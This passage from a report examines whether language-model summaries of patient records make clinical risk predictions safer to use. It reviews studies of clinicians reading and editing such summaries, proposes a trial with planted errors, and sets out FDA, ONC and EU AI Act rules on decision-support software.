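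The step-by-step text didn't make wrong advice more persuasive, but the list of five diagnoses apparently did, even though doctors use such lists to keep an open mind. Radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed this difference.

### Reading the summary instead of the chart

A summary can also do harm if doctors read it without opening the record. In the study by Verma and colleagues, doctors could use both but relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. The share was 82.7% for questions about heart procedures and 27.6% for those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug.

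Doctors got 86.7% of the answers right with the summary available and 88.1% with only the record, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a doctor who doesn't open the chart can't notice what a summary has left out, and the researchers didn't plant any errors in the summaries. The result therefore shows only that these summaries were good enough for these questions.

The time saved in practice may be small. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing records before their clinics introduced a summary tool, and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards. The study had no comparison group.

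One real-world trial is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assessment. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot. The similarity might also mean they didn't use the assessment much.

### When readers can check the statements

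The best support for checkable statements comes from an experiment outside medicine. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to decide whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. A model based its verdicts on six named concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and was right on eight of the ten emails each person saw.

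People were right 76% of the time on their own, 81% when they saw the model's prediction and 83% when they also saw its concepts. The last two figures are too close to distinguish. On the emails that the model got wrong, however, people were right 55% of the time with the prediction alone and 68% when they also saw the concepts. That difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but defenders of readable intermediate steps would predict it.

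These readers could check the email in front of them for a reply request in seconds, whereas a doctor checking a summary of 48 hours of intensive care has to search a long record. Verma and colleagues' summaries listed their source notes at the end, which the physicians especially valued, although some disliked scrolling down for each reference.

### Whether people's corrections improve the prediction

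Editing a summary could be useful even if reading it is not, or the reverse, so reading and editing need separate tests. Fan and colleagues didn't test the edits they propose for TimeSRL. The available evidence on editing comes from concept bottleneck models, and much of it involves no human editor.

Koh et al. and Cagliyan et al. took their corrections from the true labels, so their experiments show what an editor who never makes mistakes could achieve.

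Even correct edits can make a right prediction wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an experiment that strengthened the concepts the labels listed as present in each bird photograph. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits corrected 60.7% of the wrong predictions but made 9.9% of the right ones wrong.

Results with human editors are weaker. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. A model showed them its diagnosis, which was right for seven of the ten images, and the concepts behind it, such as "plaque" and "scale". The doctors could change each concept with a slider. Only seven doctors moved any sliders, and 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

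In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a similar model, and 23 of the 52 who had sliders used them. Across the two studies, Furby and colleagues found that people agreed with the model more but were not significantly more accurate, and that the sliders sometimes led people to trust the model when they shouldn't have.

In Bogani and colleagues' email study, people who could edit the concepts were right 83% of the time, the same as people who could only read them. A second study, with photographs of sparrows, gave more evidence that editing helps. Bogani and colleagues conclude that it helps when a task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the controls. The last condition is hard to interpret, because people who choose to use the controls may be more careful anyway.

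Furby and colleagues cite one clear success, a document recommender whose recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate after users edited the concepts. Users probably know their own interests better than any model does. A doctor likewise knows some facts better, such as why she gave a sedative, but she doesn't have that advantage in judging how much a rising lactate should add to the risk.

Doctors also leave errors in summaries. In Bedi and colleagues' small experiment, three clinicians edited summaries with the help of CARE and removed or rewrote only 56% of the hallucinated sentences. All three were co-authors of the paper, so they probably knew better than most doctors what to look for. Edits that make a summary more accurate can still leave the predicted probabilities poorly calibrated.

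### A trial of the whole claim

None of these trials showed clinicians a risk score together with the summary used to produce it. A trial that showed both could compare four displays, shown here for the invented patient.

| Display | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Score alone | 32% |
| Score and summary | 32% and the four sentences |
| Score and summary with a planted error | 22% and a summary that omits the vasopressor |
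| Score, summary and links | 32% and the four sentences, each linked to its entry in the record |

Every doctor should be able to open the full chart, and the software should log whether they do. Comparing the first two displays would show whether a sound summary improves decisions. The planted error changes the number as well as the text, so some doctors should see the wrong number, 22%, without a summary for comparison. If doctors accept that number more often when the faulty summary comes with it, the summary is making the error harder to catch.

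Some of the linked summaries need planted errors too, both false statements and omissions. A link beside a false "lactate fell" would take the doctor straight to the results that contradict it. But if the summary omits the vasopressor, there is no link to it, and she would find it only by chance while checking something else.

The main outcome should be a decision by doctors, such as whether to move the patient to closer monitoring, compared with the choice of experts who have read the whole chart. Doctors should also estimate the risk themselves, so that researchers can score their estimates against what happened to the patients. Researchers can measure simulatability by asking doctors a few questions about how the model's prediction would change if a fact were different. Trust ratings are worth collecting only to see whether they match the other results.

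Asking doctors for an estimate before they see the display would show which of them changed their minds. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which advice had little effect once physicians had formed a hypothesis, so asking first could make the summary seem less influential than it would be on a ward. To check for this, half of the doctors could skip the first estimate.

In a separate, later stage, doctors could edit the summaries. The researchers would then rerun the predictor and compare the old and new predicted risks with the patients' outcomes. They would need to include many summaries that were already correct, to find out how often an edit makes a good prediction worse.

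The trial would have to be large. Suppose doctors accept a wrong score 30% of the time when they see it alone and 40% of the time when they see it with a summary. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 360 decisions involving wrong scores under each condition, and more if each doctor makes several of them. Chanda and colleagues based their figure for rejecting wrong advice on 48 decisions.

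## Where the claim matters in practice and in law

A readable summary is much less useful to a nurse answering an alarm than to a doctor planning next week's discharges. All seven premises of the argument matter in both cases, but which one matters most depends on who reads the summary, how much time they have and what else they can check. The table's last column is a judgement, and other choices would be defensible.

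| Setting | Who reads the summary | Time available | Cost of an error | Premise that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Nurse or doctor at the bedside | Minutes at most | A missed deterioration, or another false alarm | The probability is right |
| Model moved to a hospital with few labelled patients | The team deciding whether to use it | Weeks | The same mistake for many patients | The predictor responds to the summary's meaning |
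| Remote monitoring of mental health | Psychiatrist or therapist | Minutes between appointments | A missed crisis, or an unwelcome call | The words carry only their ordinary meaning |
| Discharge planning | Ward doctor, nurse or social worker | Hours | An avoidable return to hospital, or wasted follow-up | The prediction depends only on the summary |

### Four readers

Suppose an intensive-care system sounds an alarm when a patient's predicted risk of death passes 30%. A patient reaches 32%, and a nurse goes to the bed. She will look at the patient and the monitor before she reads a four-sentence summary about creatinine. The alarm's usefulness depends mostly on how close 32% is to the patient's true risk.

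The summary helps even less when the system fails to flag a patient it should have flagged. If the summary omits the vasopressor and the predicted risk comes out at 22%, no alarm sounds. The error is in readable text, but nobody has a reason to open the summary of a patient who wasn't flagged.

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere has more time. Record2Vec was designed for this setting. With only a few local outcomes, the hospital can't tell whether a predicted risk of 32% is right, but it can still edit summaries and see how the predicted risk changes, because that test needs no outcomes.

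Local doctors can also read a sample of summaries for mistakes that an unfamiliar record system might cause. If the summarizer misreads a creatinine of 97 micromoles per litre (about 1.1 mg/dL) as 97 mg/dL, it may write that the patient's kidneys have failed. A doctor would notice that immediately, whereas a conventional model that misread the same number would just return a wrong risk. Until the hospital has enough outcomes to check calibration, it would be safer to use the model to rank patients than to act on its percentages.

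In remote monitoring, the clinician has no chart to compare with the summary, and few psychiatrists would want to check the 168 sensor readings behind a TimeSRL summary. The patient can confirm some of the text, such as a night with very little sleep. But nobody can confirm "localized volatility", and reward training could have given a phrase like that a different meaning for the predictor than its ordinary one. A clinician who reads the phrase in its ordinary sense may then misunderstand why the score is low.

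Readable summaries are best suited to discharge planning, because staff usually have time to open the chart and often know things that aren't in it. Suppose a nurse learns that the daughter who managed a patient's tablets has moved away. She adds this to the summary and runs the predictor again. If the system has a side channel, as RASPER does, the predicted risk may barely change, and she could easily conclude that the move hardly matters.

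### Cost, delay and privacy

Running a language model for every patient is probably cheaper than it sounds. A hospital that rewrote summaries for 40 intensive-care patients every hour would produce 960 a day. If each record is 6,000 tokens, about the average in the Stanford data that Demirel and colleagues used, the model would process about 5.8 million input tokens a day. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million, that would cost about $12 a day, plus the cost of the output tokens.

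Checking the summaries is the slow part. Clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' small experiment spent an average of 11.4 minutes per document looking for missing information. At that rate, checking 960 summaries a day would take 182 hours of clinicians' time, so an hourly alarm would have to run on summaries that almost nobody has checked. A hospital that discharges 50 patients a day and writes one summary for each would need nine and a half hours a day, which is a lot but conceivable.

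Delay also matters more for the alarm than at discharge, where a wait of a minute or two makes no difference. A conventional model can recalculate a risk as soon as a new measurement arrives, while a summary describes the patient at the time of writing. The invented patient's blood pressure fell to 58 at hour 30. If the system had written summaries only at hours 24 and 36, news of the fall would have reached the predictor six hours late.

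Hospitals must also decide where to run the language model. US privacy law lets a hospital send identifiable records to an outside company if a contract requires the company to protect them. A hospital can avoid sending records by running the model on its own computers, and some of these systems, including TimeSRL, use models small enough for that.

A readable summary creates a privacy risk of its own. A stolen file of step counts and Bluetooth readings takes some work to interpret, but anyone can understand a paragraph that describes a named person as isolated and sleeping badly. If the hospital stores summaries so that clinicians can review past predictions, it needs to protect them as carefully as psychiatric notes.

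### Summaries that clinicians already read

Epic, a large US supplier of medical record systems, offers language-model summaries of patients' charts. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record and request a summary. Both tools produce text for people to read, and neither appears to pass its summaries to a model that calculates a risk score.

A hospital that stores its chart summaries could add that second stage in an afternoon by computing embeddings of the summaries and fitting a logistic regression to past outcomes. It would then also be using the summaries to predict outcomes, a use for which nobody had tested them.

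Updates would be another problem. When a supplier replaces the language model that writes its summaries, doctors may notice only that the prose reads better. But the wording and emphasis would also differ from those of the summaries the predictor was trained on, so its calibration could change immediately.

### The US exemption for software that a clinician can review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software intended for diagnosing or treating disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four statutory criteria, and software must meet all of them:

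1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

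Software that fails a criterion isn't illegal. It remains a device, and FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective.

The fourth criterion sounds like a legal version of the argument for readable summaries. As early as 2018, the lawyers Evans and Ossorio devoted a section of *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* to whether such software can provide explanations that a doctor can understand.

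FDA has since revised its interpretation, replacing the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issuing a slightly corrected version of the new guidance on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions the statute did not contain.

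FDA's current guidance is more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation. The agency used to expect a list of options, but now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Its examples show that much still depends on urgency and the kind of data.

| FDA does not expect to regulate | FDA treats as a device |
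|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
| Follow-up options for a patient with lung disease, from age and average daily steps | Risk of hospitalization for heart failure, from daily readings such as heart rate and blood pressure |
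| Options for intravenous fluids, from daily blood chemistry results | Size of a heart attack, from repeated troponin tests over 24 hours |

The examples in the left column also have to meet the fourth criterion.

An alarm based on the invented patient's record would belong in the right column. The FDA gives an almost identical example: software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings from the patient's record to detect deterioration and alert staff. This software fails the first criterion because repeated measurements form a pattern.

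The boundary is less clear for laboratory results. Daily blood chemistry, including creatinine, appears on one side and repeated troponin tests on the other. FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single measurement and continuous sampling. The invented patient's creatinine, measured four times in 44 hours, is somewhere in between.

FDA doesn't discuss two-stage pipelines, but a product probably can't escape the first criterion by putting a written summary between the hourly readings and the predictor. The predictor receives only text, but software wrote that text from the readings, so the product as a whole still analyses them. FDA does treat a radiologist's written findings differently from the image itself, and software can draft a report from those findings without failing the criterion, but in that case a radiologist wrote the findings.

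Mental-health monitoring software may or may not be exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA accepts average daily steps as an input to exempt software, and it doesn't count an activity tracker as a medical device unless the maker intends it for a medical purpose. It is stricter about frequent measurements taken for a medical purpose. The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals, so an app that gave the same recommendations to patients would be a device.

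### Whether a generated summary is the "basis"

Discharge planning is the most likely of the four settings to meet the first three criteria. FDA's examples of exempt software include tools that recommend assessments before discharge and help staff assemble discharge papers. FDA doesn't mention a readmission score based on a generated summary, so whether such a score is exempt depends largely on what a professional needs in order to review the basis of the recommendation.

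FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information:

- the intended use, the intended users and the patients the software is for
- the inputs it requires, how to obtain them and how good they need to be
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing, corrupted or unexpected

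A generated summary can supply only part of the fourth item. A four-sentence summary about creatinine and blood pressure leaves out who was in the training data and how often the predictor is wrong. The developer would have to put that information in the labelling or elsewhere in the software.

Even describing the patient takes some care, because an ordinary summary doesn't show which tests nobody ordered. The templates of Demirel and colleagues print "No data" in an empty field. FDA also wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". A summary that left out the vasopressor would fail on this point, even if the rest of it were accurate.

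One of the FDA's examples resembles this case. The software analyses a patient's record, including a mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the use isn't urgent. The FDA still considers it a device because the doctor can't tell which information it considered, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

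A pipeline with a bottleneck deals well with the first objection, since the doctor can read everything the predictor received about the patient. RASPER would have to display the codes as well to allow this. The objection about key variables is harder to answer unless the system also scores each piece of evidence, as the additive design of McInerney and colleagues does.

FDA says that clearly understanding how the logic was applied to the patient will help a professional understand the basis of a recommendation. This advice is the closest the guidance comes to explanatory faithfulness, and developers may meet it in other ways. FDA doesn't ask them to test whether editing the stated reasons changes the output.

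The statutory criterion depends on what the software is intended to enable, and FDA adds that some developers may need usability testing. Such testing can show that doctors find and understand the summary, but a plausible summary that had little to do with the prediction might also do very well in the test.

Software can also fail the fourth criterion when its summary is faithful. FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. Improving the summary would therefore not secure the exemption for an intensive-care alarm. The developer would need to treat the system as a device and produce evidence that it works.

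A product can combine exempt and non-exempt functions. FDA counts patient reports and summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion, so a chart summary might be exempt while the alarm calculated from it is not.

### What record systems have to disclose

Separate federal rules cover the information that health record systems give users about predictive tools. ONC, the health department's technology office (known in 2025 as ASTP), certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs.

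The rules for predictive tools date from a regulation called HTI-1. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a definition that covers any decision-support technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A two-stage pipeline fits this definition. Developers don't have to include such tools in certified software, but they must describe any they do include.

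The description consists of 31 "source attributes", such as who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, its known risks and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users must be able to view a plain-language version directly, by drilling down or through a link. Developers must also manage the tools' risks.

These requirements end on 28 December 2026. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025, in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven more, and one of those revisions would have ended the "model card" requirements for AI. The final rule removes only 14 criteria but still ends the model card requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's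 audit office, confirms that the rule came out on 28 October and gives its effective date.

*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an essay on a medical AI blog, gives ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance was burdensome and discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

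A large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a strong objection, because whether doctors read the cards is a poor measure of how useful they are to the people who choose the software.

The source attributes documented the tool as a whole and never required an explanation of any one patient's prediction, so removing them doesn't remove a duty to explain predictions faithfully. Hospitals do lose a guaranteed source of evidence for other premises, especially those about which inputs the predictor uses and how it performed in validation.

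Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools also fall outside FDA's review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum for them. A discharge tool could be one of them. Its developer would still have a reason to publish much of the same information, because FDA recommends it for meeting the fourth criterion. But FDA doesn't review exempt software before hospitals use it, so a hospital may be the first outsider to examine it.

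The essay's advice is to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and to request them again with every model update. For a summary-based predictor, a hospital should ask for more than that:

- a complete list of the predictor's inputs, including any codes or measurements that bypass the summary
- the name and version of the summarizer, with notice before either changes
- whether training rewarded the summarizer for accurate predictions
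- calibration results, including results after clinicians edit the summaries
- the results of intervention tests

Hospitals should also keep their own records of overrides and edits. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. Of every 100 requests, then, clinicians approved 22 of the 38 that the AI had not. The public knows this only because officials kept records, which were obtained through a lawsuit.

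### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on both the developer of a high-risk system and the organization that uses it. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment does. Systems that sort emergency patients by urgency are on a separate list of high-risk uses.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. A readable summary may help a doctor interpret a score, but the Act doesn't require one, and good instructions could be enough without it.

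Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. This requirement is closest to the seventh premise, since it concerns what the reader can do. A doctor can override a predicted risk of 32% without knowing what produced it, so a hospital could meet this requirement with a predictor that nobody can explain.

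Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital buying a system should confirm which date applies to it.

Of the three, only Article 86 gives the patient a right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a system on the list, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device isn't on that list. So a patient whom a triage system placed far back in the queue might have this right, but a patient given a high readmission score by a medical device generally would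 not.

Even the triage patient is entitled only to a clear account of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could truthfully reply that the system gave her a low priority score and that a nurse reviewed her symptoms and agreed. She would then know how the hospital used the score, but not why it was low.
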